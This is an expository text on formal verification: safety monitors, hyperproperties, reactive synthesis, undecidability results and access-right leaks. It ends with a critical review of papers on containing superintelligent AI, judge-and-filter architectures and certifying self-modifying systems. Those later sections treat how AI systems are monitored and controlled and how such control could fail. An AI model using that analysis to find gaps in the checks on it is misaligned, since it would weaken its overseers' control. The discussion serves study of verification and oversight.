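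Running a separate monitor for each half of G ¬read ∨ G ¬send enforces too strict a rule. The monitor for "never reads" stops the program before its first read, and the monitor for "never sends" stops it before its first send. Together they enforce G ¬read ∧ G ¬send, so the program can do neither. The pair is sound, but it also stops a program that only reads files, which the owner's rule allows.

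A correct monitor has to treat "never reads or never sends" as one rule and stop the program only when its next action would leave both parts broken. It allows the program's first read, because "never sends" can still hold, and records that "never reads" has failed. From then on, it stops the program before any send. If a send comes first, the monitor allows it and stops the program before any later read.

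Separate monitors can be even more restrictive than this. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, give the example of a system that must output either all 0s or all 1s. A bad prefix is any sequence that contains 01 or 10. But separate monitors for "all 0s" and "all 1s", running side by side, would block the first output, whether it was 0 or 1.

Moving the "always" outside the "or" doesn't help, because G(¬read ∨ ¬send) only requires the program not to read and send at the same moment. If each step contains one action, every trace satisfies this, including one in which the program reads a file and then sends it.

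A monitor may also need some reasoning to notice that an alternative has failed. Kupferman and Vardi consider the formula

G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)).

The second alternative requires q to be both true and false at the next moment. That is impossible, so the formula means the same as G p and is violated as soon as p fails. A monitor that follows the formula literally would wait one more step to check q, which is too late to prevent the violation. Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a safety formula at the earliest possible moment can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. An automaton that catches every violating trace, though perhaps a little late, can be much smaller for the kinds of formula people normally write.

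### Rules that compare one run with another

No combination of these operators expresses "the output reveals nothing about the secret", because that isn't a property of single traces. Suppose the secret and the output are one bit each, and the rule is a set of allowed traces. A program that always outputs 0 reveals nothing, so the set must include *secret 0, output 0* and *secret 1, output 0*. A program that always outputs 1 also reveals nothing, so the set must include *secret 0, output 1* and *secret 1, output 1*. The rule then allows every trace, so a program that prints the secret satisfies it.

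McLean proved in 1994 that information-flow rules of this kind are not properties. Clarkson and Schneider named the wider class in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, where each system is a set of traces. Another of their examples is "the mean response time over all runs is below one second". A very slow run may be acceptable if there are enough fast ones, so nobody can judge it in isolation.

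Removing some of a program's possible traces never makes the program violate a property, but it can make the program violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret.

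Some hyperproperties become ordinary safety properties when one compares two copies of the program. Let h be a secret variable and l a public one, and consider the program "if h = 1, set l to 1; otherwise set l to 0". Make a second copy with the variables renamed h′ and l′, and run it after the first. Then check the following claim about the combined program:

if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ when both copies have finished, whatever h and h′ are.

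With h = 1 and h′ = 0, the copies finish with l = 1 and l′ = 0, so the claim is false and the program leaks. The program "set l to h − h" passes, even though it uses the secret, because both copies always finish with 0. The claim is about single traces of the combined program, and it is a partial-correctness property, which is a kind of safety property. This technique is called self-composition.

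It works here because two finite runs are enough to expose a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if k finite runs are always enough to expose one. For example, if a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs, a violation may take k runs to show. They prove that a system satisfies a k-safety rule exactly when k copies running in parallel satisfy a corresponding safety property. Engineers can therefore use existing proof methods and many existing tools. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* argues this for TLA+, which has a model checker (a tool that searches a system's possible states for violations).

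For the downloaded program, the two copies would receive different file contents but otherwise the same input, and the proof would have to show that they send the same messages. This property allows a harmless "hello" after a read, which the file-and-message rule forbids. The proof is larger, though, because a program with a thousand states has up to a million pairs of states.

The claim about l and l′ also doesn't cover runs that never finish. A program that loops forever when the secret is 1 and stops when the secret is 0 satisfies the claim, although anyone who waits long enough can make a good guess at the secret.

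This method does not work for some other rules. If a program outputs a random bit unrelated to the secret, two copies will often disagree, and the check will reject the program even though it leaks nothing. Generalized noninterference, a rule meant for such systems, requires that for any two traces the system also has a third, with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. A finite set of runs can never refute this, because the third trace may exist but not have been observed yet, so no fixed number of copies turns the rule into a safety property.

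## Checking that any program could satisfy the property

A program that does nothing satisfies every safety property that can be satisfied, if it alone controls what goes into the trace. But traces often include events the program doesn't control. For example, no AI agent can guarantee the safety property "the conversation never contains a password", because the trace includes the user's messages and the user may type one.

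*Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, 1989) describes such a rule as one that constrains the environment, meaning everything that affects the trace but lies outside the implementer's control. The paper treats a specification as an endless game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy, which is a way of choosing each output from what has happened so far that wins whatever the environment does. A safety property is realizable if the environment can't force the bad thing to happen. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a winning strategy as a program or a circuit.

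Abadi and his co-authors allow a strategy to be any function, even one that no computer can calculate. The specification of HALTS is therefore realizable in their sense, although no program meets it. This cannot happen with specifications in linear temporal logic, because whenever the system has a winning strategy, it has one that a program with finite memory can follow.

### A rule that requires knowing the future

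Take a system that receives one bit and outputs one bit in each step, and the rule

G(output ↔ X input),

where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The output now must equal the input at the next step. The rule is consistent, since a trace in which every bit is 0 satisfies it. But the system has to choose its first output before it sees the second input. If it outputs 0, the environment can send 1, and if it outputs 1, the environment can send 0. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, says that realizing a rule of this kind "requires clairvoyance".

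The reverse rule, G(input ↔ X output), is easy to satisfy because the system only has to remember one bit. Realizability therefore depends on who controls each variable as well as on the formula. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) gives a similar rule as its example of a realizable specification: the system grants a request one step after receiving it, and at no other time. The printed version accidentally lists the request as the system's variable and the grant as the environment's, which turns it into the earlier rule that requires the system to know the next input in advance.

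Whether a program can satisfy a property also depends on the order of moves within a step. A system that moves second can satisfy "the output equals the input in the same step" by copying the input. If the system moves first, as it does in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019), the environment can always violate the property by sending the opposite bit.

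Experts have confused consistency with realizability. Pnueli recalls that around 1981 Emerson and Wolper, who later co-wrote the 1989 paper, each concluded that a temporal specification is realizable whenever some model satisfies it. Programs derived on that basis work only if the environment cooperates fully.

Abadi and colleagues show that for practically every unrealizable specification anyone would write, the environment has a single plan that defeats every system, even one whose designer knows the plan in advance. In this example, the plan is to send the opposite of the last output. Such a plan is called a counterstrategy, and an engineer can study it to see why the specification is unrealizable.

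### A printer with two clients

An arbiter is a program that decides which client may use a shared resource. Suppose two clients share a printer. In each step the environment decides which clients make a request (r1, r2), and the arbiter then decides which clients receive a grant (g1, g2). It must never grant both at once:

G ¬(g1 ∧ g2).

Suppose the owner also wants every request to receive a grant in the same step:

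G(r1 → g1) ∧ G(r2 → g2).

The environment wins on its first move by having both clients make requests at the same time. If the arbiter grants neither request or only one, it leaves a request unanswered, and if it grants both, it breaks the first rule. The specification is still consistent, because the arbiter could satisfy it on any trace where the clients never make requests at the same time.

Now give the arbiter one more step:

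G(r1 → (g1 ∨ X g1)) ∧ G(r2 → (g2 ∨ X g2)).

The arbiter wins by granting client 1 in odd-numbered steps and client 2 in even-numbered steps. If both clients ask in step 1, client 1 gets its grant at once and client 2 gets one in step 2. If both ask again in step 2, client 2's grant answers both of its requests, and client 1 gets its next grant in step 3. Any two consecutive steps contain a grant for each client, so no request waits too long.

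The added "or" makes the rule implementable because it allows more traces. The rule is still a safety property because both alternatives have a deadline, but a monitor could not enforce it by halting the program. Three clients would need a window of three steps, because they might all make requests at once and the arbiter can serve only one per step.

The alternating arbiter also grants the printer to clients that haven't asked for it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that a synthesis tool may return such a program if nothing in the specification forbids it. Suppose the owner adds that a client may receive a grant only if it is asking now or asked one step ago. The arbiter can still win by following two instructions:

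- If a client has been waiting since the previous step, grant that client.
- Otherwise, grant a client that is asking now, and choose client 1 if both are.

| Step | Who asks | Who is waiting from the step before | Who gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | nobody | client 1 |
| 2 | both | client 2 | client 2 |
| 3 | client 2 | client 1 | client 1 |
| 4 | nobody | client 2 | client 2 |

An algorithm can find this strategy by working backwards from the situations where the arbiter loses. In the method Pnueli describes for "always" rules, the algorithm starts with all the states that obey the rule. It then discards any state where the environment can make a move that the system can't answer by reaching a remaining state, and repeats this until there are no more states to discard. The system wins from the states that are left.

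For this arbiter, a state records who is waiting: nobody, client 1, client 2 or both. If both are waiting, the arbiter would have to grant both now, so the algorithm discards that state. If one client is waiting, the arbiter can grant it, which leaves at most the other client waiting. If nobody is waiting, the arbiter can grant either client, which leaves at most one waiting. The algorithm keeps these three states, and the arbiter starts in one of them, so it wins. The result also gives an invariant, "at most one client is waiting", for proving the program correct.

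### Repairing an unrealizable specification

When no program can satisfy a specification, the engineer needs to find out which requirements conflict. An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees (requirements on the system) that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. In the same-step arbiter, all three guarantees form a core. Removing the ban on double grants would let the arbiter grant both clients, and removing one client's guarantee would let it ignore that client.

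Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter with two cores. An outside signal, a, shows whether the resource is accessible, and the guarantees are

- G(r1 → F g1)
- G(r2 → F g2)
- G(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)).

The environment wins by sending one request from client 1 and then keeping a false forever.

One way to find a core is to remove the guarantees one at a time, putting a guarantee back if the rest become realizable without it. Removing client 1's guarantee first leaves the rest unrealizable, because the environment can shut out client 2 in the same way, so that guarantee stays out. Removing either of the other two would then make the last one realizable, so those two form a core. Starting with client 2's guarantee gives the other core. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) explains that the method works because adding guarantees can never make an unrealizable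 specification realizable.

The paper's example is a lift that serves three floors. Among other things, it must start on the first floor, must not move up unless somebody has pressed a button, and must visit the second floor infinitely often. These three requirements conflict because the lift can never leave the first floor if nobody ever presses a button. They form one of six cores. The rule against moving up without a request belongs to all six, so it is the only guarantee that the engineer could change on its own to make the specification realizable.

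A core shows which requirements conflict, but the engineer still has to decide which one to give up. In the example with the access signal, both cores contain the access rule, but the owner may care about that rule most. If so, the engineer can weaken the two response guarantees or add an assumption about the environment.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah show both repairs. Their weaker guarantee for client 1 is

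G(r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1)),

with a matching one for client 2. After client 1 asks, access must be closed or client 2 must have a grant in every step until client 1 gets its own. This gives away more than it seems to. An arbiter that grants client 2 whenever access is open, and never grants client 1, satisfies all the new requirements. It is worth looking for such strategies before accepting a weaker rule.

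The other repair keeps the guarantees and adds the assumption G F a, meaning that access opens infinitely often. Kress-Gazit and Torfah add it because an environment that keeps access closed forever may not be realistic. But a synthesis tool can't check whether an assumption is true of the physical world. Pnueli gives the example of an arbiter whose two clients each keep the resource until they release it. A client that never released it would shut out the other forever, so the specification is unrealizable unless it requires clients to release the resource.

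### Assumptions that the system can break

Specifications with assumptions usually have the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". This is equivalent to "the assumption fails or the guarantee holds", so a system can comply by making the assumption fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the players gets injured, and then injures one of them.

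Suppose a robot works in the same room as a person at a bench. Its specification says that if the person is never within two metres of the robot, the robot never moves faster than half a metre per second:

G ¬near → G ¬fast.

Moving the negation inwards gives F near ∨ G ¬fast. This specification allows the robot to drive fast around the room all morning and then drive up to the bench in the afternoon, because a single moment of nearness makes the assumption false for the whole trace.

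The same thing can happen in software. In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, the assumption is that a client makes infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that every request receives a grant one step later. An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the client has to either repeat it or stay silent forever, and both break the assumption.

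One remedy is to require the system to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out the arbiter that never grants anything, because the arbiter misses its first deadline while the client is still behaving properly. It also rules out the robot's morning of speeding, but the robot could still drive slowly to the bench and speed up once it gets there. The remedy also fails if the guarantee is only that each request eventually receives a grant, because an arbiter that never grants anything doesn't break that guarantee at any particular moment.

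A stricter remedy is to accept only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the system does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) sets out this condition. An engineer can check it by solving the game with the roles of system and environment swapped. "Access opens infinitely often" passes, because the environment alone controls access. "The person is never near the robot" fails, because the robot can approach the person. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. The condition also rules out the assumption about the client, although waiting for a grant before asking again is normal behaviour.

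The simplest solution for the robot is to drop the assumption. The robot controls its own speed, so "never fast" is realizable without any condition. More generally, an engineer should attach an assumption only to the guarantees that need it and leave safety rules unconditional where possible.

Assumptions can also fail without the system causing the failure. The same-step arbiter becomes realizable if we assume that the two clients never make requests in the same step. But if they do so even once, the implication allows the arbiter to ignore every later request. Robust synthesis methods avoid this by measuring how badly each side breaks its rules, for example by counting the steps in which it does so, and allowing the system only a small violation when the environment's violation is small. A robust arbiter would miss one of the two simultaneous requests and then handle later requests normally.

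Bloem and colleagues want a system to meet its guarantees when the assumptions about its environment hold, and to do as well as it can when they don't. They also want it to keep trying to meet its guarantees even if it can't in the worst case, and to help the environment satisfy the assumptions where possible. None of the eleven approaches they compared achieved all four goals.

### The cost of checking, and what tools can do

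Abadi and colleagues studied specifications that combine a finite-state machine with a condition on its infinite runs. Checking that such a specification is consistent takes polynomial time. Checking that it is realizable is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and their algorithm for this takes exponential time.

For linear temporal logic, Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that this check takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton that may guess what will happen later, and the other from removing the guesses, which a real system can't make. A bound of 2^(2^n) is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. According to Pnueli, this result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

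Many useful specifications are much easier to check. An algorithm can solve a game for "always p" in time linear in the size of the game. Generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a larger fragment of temporal logic whose games can be solved in polynomial time. Its assumptions and guarantees can describe the initial state, relate each state to the next, or require something to happen infinitely often. The lift and the arbiter with the two-step window both fit this pattern. However, each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states in the game.

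Synthesis tools compete every year in SYNTCOMP. In 2025, the tools had an hour for each of 1,586 specifications in temporal logic. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and SemML solved 1,295. In April 2026, Křetínský and colleagues reported that a new version of SemML decided realizability for 1,412 of 1,585 specifications, with half an hour for each. All four tools in their comparison solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, and none of them solved the hardest 128.

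Language models now do better than the dedicated tools. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to write either a circuit that meets the specification or a counterstrategy that proves no circuit can. A model checker verified every answer, so the user doesn't have to trust the language model. If an answer was wrong, the checker returned a counterexample for the next attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications at the first attempt, more than half of them unrealizable, and 1,467 (92 percent) after up to two corrections. With its reasoning switched off, it solved only 123.

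That guarantee no longer holds when one design has to work for any number of clients, because no algorithm can check every such design. The models' designs still passed every check on about 36 to 38 of 57 such problems, but the checks covered only particular numbers of clients.

Realizability can become undecidable when several programs must cooperate but have different information. Pnueli and Rosner proved this in 1990 for two processes that each see a different part of the input and can't communicate. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that realizability is still undecidable, even for safety properties, when two processes exchange messages in rounds, each message contains everything its sender knows, and at least one message arrives in every round. This is because a sender may not know whether its latest message arrived.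 The paper also proves that for a broad class of unreliable links, realizability is decidable exactly when the processes can repeatedly reach agreement within a bounded time.

Some cases are still easy. For example, the alternating arbiter can run as two separate programs, one for each client, that only count steps and never exchange messages.

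## What no general checker can decide

Even when engineers know that a specification is realizable, they still have to check the program written for it. No tool can read every program in an ordinary programming language and always report correctly whether it obeys a given rule, even one as simple as never opening a certain valve. The proof starts from the halting problem, which the specification HALTS describes.

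### From halting to a forbidden valve

The argument goes back to Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Suppose a program called HALTS always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program stops on a given input. Then anyone could write a second program, CONTRARY, that takes the text of a program P and uses HALTS to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS reports that P stops, and stops if HALTS reports that P loops forever. When CONTRARY is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what HALTS reports. HALTS is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

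Now suppose a vendor sells a checker for the software of a chemical plant. It supposedly reads any program and always reports correctly whether the program will ever open a forbidden valve. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate M on x, without passing any of M's commands to the plant.
2. Open the valve.

The new program opens the valve exactly when M stops on x. A checker that was right about every program could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. This kind of argument, called a reduction, works for many other rules. For the file-and-message rule, the new program would read a file, simulate M on x and then send a message.

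Short programs can be hard to judge too. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and open the valve if they find any. This program never opens the valve, but showing this requires Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

It is easier to confirm that a program violates a safety property than that it satisfies one. Any violation shows up in some finite run, so a tool that tries every input for more and more steps will eventually find it. If the program is safe, the search runs forever without confirming that.

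### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that the halting problem is one case of something much more general. His paper speaks of sets of numbers that a program can list, but the usual modern version speaks of the functions that programs compute:

If some computable functions have a property P and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has P.

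The theorem has several conditions:

- The algorithm has to handle every program in a language that can express any computation.
- The property concerns what the program returns for each input, if it returns anything. "The text contains a loop" is a property of the text, and a tool can decide it by reading.
- The property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and some don't.
- The algorithm must always finish and always be right.

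The proof resembles the valve argument. For the property "returns double its input", we build a program from M and x that receives a number y, simulates M on x, and then returns 2y. This program doubles its input if M stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. A perfect checker for doubling would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem covers the valve rule if opening the valve counts as part of the program's output, but it does not cover a rule with a deadline. A tool can check whether a program opens the valve within its first thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. This works even if the question covers every input, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in that time, which leaves a finite number of cases.

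Even if every program is guaranteed to finish, no general checker can decide whether a program is safe when there are infinitely many possible inputs, as Rice also showed. For example, a program could receive a number n, simulate M on x for n steps, and open the valve only if M has stopped by then. This program finishes on every input, but it is safe on every input only if M never stops on x.

### Checkers that fail and programs that don't

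A checker for all programs must therefore fail in at least one of three ways. It may miss violations, as testing does. It may reject good programs, like the crude checker that rejects any program containing both a read and a send. Or it may sometimes fail to finish, like the search for a violating run. A checker that returns "don't know" counts as rejecting good programs, since the owner still has no assurance.

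Undecidability means that no single method can correctly answer every question in some infinite collection. It does not make a particular program impossible to verify. Rice remarked that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions". For example, we can tell without a general method that a program whose only instruction is "stop" never opens the valve.

Still, no trustworthy proof system can prove the safety of every safe program. If one could, a tool could search through all possible proofs while running the program on more and more inputs to look for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the tool would solve the valve problem, which is impossible. Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives an example of a safe program without a proof. The program searches for a contradiction in the proof system and opens the valve if it finds one. If the system is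 consistent, the program is safe, but the system can't prove it. A stronger system may be able to, and an engineer can usually avoid writing such a program.

### Finite memory

The halting proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with b bits of memory, counting everything that can affect its next step, has 2^b possible states. If it runs for more than 2^b steps without outside input, it must repeat a state, and from then on it loops forever. A tool can therefore decide whether the machine ever opens the valve by simulating it for that long.

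For 20 bits, that is about a million steps. For 80 bits it is about 1.2 × 10^24, which would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, treat 2^80 as tractable, which seems generous, and contrast it with the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with one megabit of memory (only 125 kilobytes). That number has 301,030 digits. They also argue that the checking computer must be much bigger than the computer it checks. In fact the simulation needs only about twice the memory, since a counter of b bits can keep track of the steps, but the time it would take makes it infeasible.

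The reply that real machines have finite memory also works for only one size of machine at a time. If there is no limit on the machine's size, no algorithm can decide whether a program opens the valve on some machine, because any program that stops needs only a finite amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes this objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, using a theorem that Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in all finite structures, although exhaustive search can check it in any single one. The objection matters for software that must run on machines of any size. A plant operator has one particular machine, for which the only obstacle is the number of states. When the part that matters is as small as the arbiter's three or four states, exhaustive search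 works well.

### Can an access right leak?

Undecidability can also turn up in systems that nobody would think of as programming languages. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied the rules by which users of a shared computer give one another access to files. They described the state of such a system as an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a running process) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe execute one and read the other:

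| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through a fixed list of commands. A command first checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a short series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, the command "confer read" checks that the first user owns the file and then enters "read" in the second user's cell for that file. Commands contain no loops and can't call one another.

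Before Sam gives Joe a right, he may want to know whether it could spread to people he doesn't trust. Harrison and colleagues say that a right leaks if some sequence of commands enters it into an access matrix cell that didn't contain it just before. "This right never leaks" is a safety property. Some leaks are harmless, such as sharing a file with a friend, so to get a useful answer Sam should leave himself and everyone else he trusts out of the matrix and then ask whether the remaining subjects could make the right leak.

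No algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Harrison and colleagues prove this by using the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each tape cell the machine has reached becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which preserves the order of the cells. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject whose cell the machine is reading.

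Suppose the machine is in state q at the second cell, which contains X, and its instructions are to replace X with Y, move left and enter state p. The corresponding command checks that the first subject owns the second and that the second has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces q and X with Y and gives the first subject the right p over itself. When the machine moves past the last cell it has used, another command creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide whether that happens for all machines. Even for a single well-chosen set of commands, no algorithm can decide whether the right leaks for every starting matrix.

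Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. If no command can create anything, the matrix has a fixed size and finitely many possible contents. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, and ten users with a hundred files and four kinds of right have up to 2^4,400 possible matrices. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but few real systems are that simple, because creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

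The original proof for single-operation commands assumed that a search for leaks can ignore commands that delete things, a mistake that several textbooks repeated. Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this assumption is wrong under the original paper's own definition of a leak. For instance, if every cell already contains a right and no command creates subjects or objects, the right can leak only if one command deletes it from a cell and another puts it back. They give a corrected proof of the same result. They also suggest a more natural definition, in which a right leaks only if it reaches a cell that didn't contain it at the start, and show that the question is still undecidable in general.

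Security is much easier to decide for some more useful systems. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but one test accepts only unambiguous grammars, and most programming languages have a grammar that passes. Harrison and colleagues hoped for a similar test for access rules but expected it to be very difficult to find.

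### Containing a superintelligence

Several papers apply these theorems to AI, and some draw sweeping conclusions. What each paper proves depends on whether its claim covers every program, every input or every future version of a system.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. By the paper's definition, containing it requires a control program that stops the AI from acting if the result would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. The central proof is the valve reduction with a different last step. It uses a program that simulates a machine T on an input I and then carries out an instruction that harms humans. A perfect checker for harm would therefore decide whether T stops on I.

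This shows that no checker is right about every program and every input. A superintelligence is one program, so this result alone does not rule out a checker for it. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that the state of the world can supply any input. Under these assumptions, predicting the superintelligence would require predicting every program on every input.

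The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers need to predict particular programs, and often do. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The reply adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

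CSER is right about particular programs. The suggestion about not running arbitrary programs is less useful now that AI agents routinely write and run new code. But a system that can run any program may still be possible to contain. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, and is designed to keep that code away from the user's files without predicting what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof relies on this kind of containment, because it assumes that T is isolated from the outside world and so can't hurt anyone while it runs. They object that complete isolation would lose the benefits of a superintelligence, and that even a narrow channel for talking to people may be dangerous. Those worries are serious, but they don't follow from the halting problem.

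Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the control program must allow everything harmless. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious controller that blocks whatever it can't show to be harmless. Such a controller will block some harmless actions, possibly many, but it need not let any harm through.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. There are undecidable questions about any system that can run every program, including an ordinary programming language interpreter. But one can still prove that an interpreter with no connection to a valve never opens it.

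### Building AI systems from proven parts

Melo and colleagues start from the same theorem and reach a more useful conclusion. They assume that a judge already exists, a function that takes a model's input and output and determines whether the output is acceptable. No algorithm can decide for every model whether all its outputs are acceptable, but designers can choose which models to consider. They can start from a few parts they have proved acceptable, combine them only in ways that preserve the property, and build an unlimited number of acceptable systems. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of the paper, therefore argues that alignment should come from a system's architecture and not from checks on a finished model.

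Their simplest construction is a filter. The judge examines each output of the model, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a harmless standard reply instead. As long as the model always finishes, everything the system returns is then acceptable, whatever the model produces. An agent that calls a model in a loop may never finish, so they add a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps.

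The condition that combinations preserve the property easily fails. A program that only reads files obeys the file-and-message rule, and so does one that only sends messages, but running the first and then the second violates the rule. A judge that checks each output separately would miss this, because whether a message is allowed depends on earlier events in the trace.

The paper also overstates its case when it says that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This holds when the input has a fixed length, as in the paper's neural network example, because one could in principle try all 2^L inputs of L bits, but the program that simulates M for n steps shows that it fails when inputs can be any length. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge may be harder still.

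### Checking every input

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A procedure is tractable if its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. A procedure can have any two of these properties. For example, an exact solver can be sound and complete but very slow.

One half of the argument uses worst-case results. The problem is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, and NP-hard for ordinary neural networks. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not in the undecidable class, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. These results are about checking every system, so a quick proof may still exist for the particular system somebody wants to deploy.

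The other half depends on "every input". A quick procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and a system may misbehave on one that nobody tried. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 percent of inputs, so the threshold must be at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so testing can't tell them apart if no test input falls in that gap.

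This is a good argument against relying on tests, but Agarwal applies it to every tractable verifier. A verifier that can read the classifier only has to compare the classifier's threshold with 0.05. Proofs regularly cover infinitely many inputs. The proof of Euclid's algorithm, for example, covers all pairs of positive whole numbers. The claim that all three goals conflict therefore depends on the worst-case results, unless the verifier has no access to the system's internals.

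### Systems that change themselves

A safety proof for a system's current version may not hold for its next version. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function that turns each program into its next version. He proves that, for certain update functions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its safety status, meaning that it is safe both before and after the update or unsafe both before and after. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be, and that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have lasting safety certificates.

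This doesn't follow, as one of Gumbau Mezquita's own examples shows. The property is "finishes on every input", and the update makes a program run forever on every input except 0. Every program that has the property loses it, so anyone who knows that the current version has it can answer "no". The theorem still holds here, but only because nobody can decide in general whether the current version has the property.

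The worry itself is sound, and the valve reduction gives a simpler version of it. Suppose a harmless system stores a program M and an input x. At each update it simulates one more step of M on x, and if M has stopped, it installs a version that opens the valve. Anyone can check a single update by running it and looking at the result, but knowing that every future version is safe requires knowing that M never stops on x.

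An engineer can avoid this by restricting how the system may change. Suppose a separate checker, which the system can't alter, installs a new version only if it comes with a valid proof that it never opens the valve. Then every version is safe, however many there are and however much they differ. Gumbau Mezquita correctly points out two drawbacks: the system has to wait for each check, and it can't install a safe upgrade if the proof is too hard to find. However, a series of certificates can add up to a lasting one, which he denies. If the checker is fixed, "the installed version has a valid proof" is an invariant, so nobody has to predict the upgrades. Whether anyone could produce such proofs for a large AI system is a separate question.

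He also argues against using one general AI to supervise another, because the supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and would need a supervisor of its own. That argument may apply to a supervisor that has to work out by itself whether a system is safe, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which can be far simpler than whatever found the proof. In the synthesis experiments, for instance, the model checker didn't have to be able to design circuits to verify the ones language models produced.

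### A checker that people trust

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025, for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it may answer "don't know". A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

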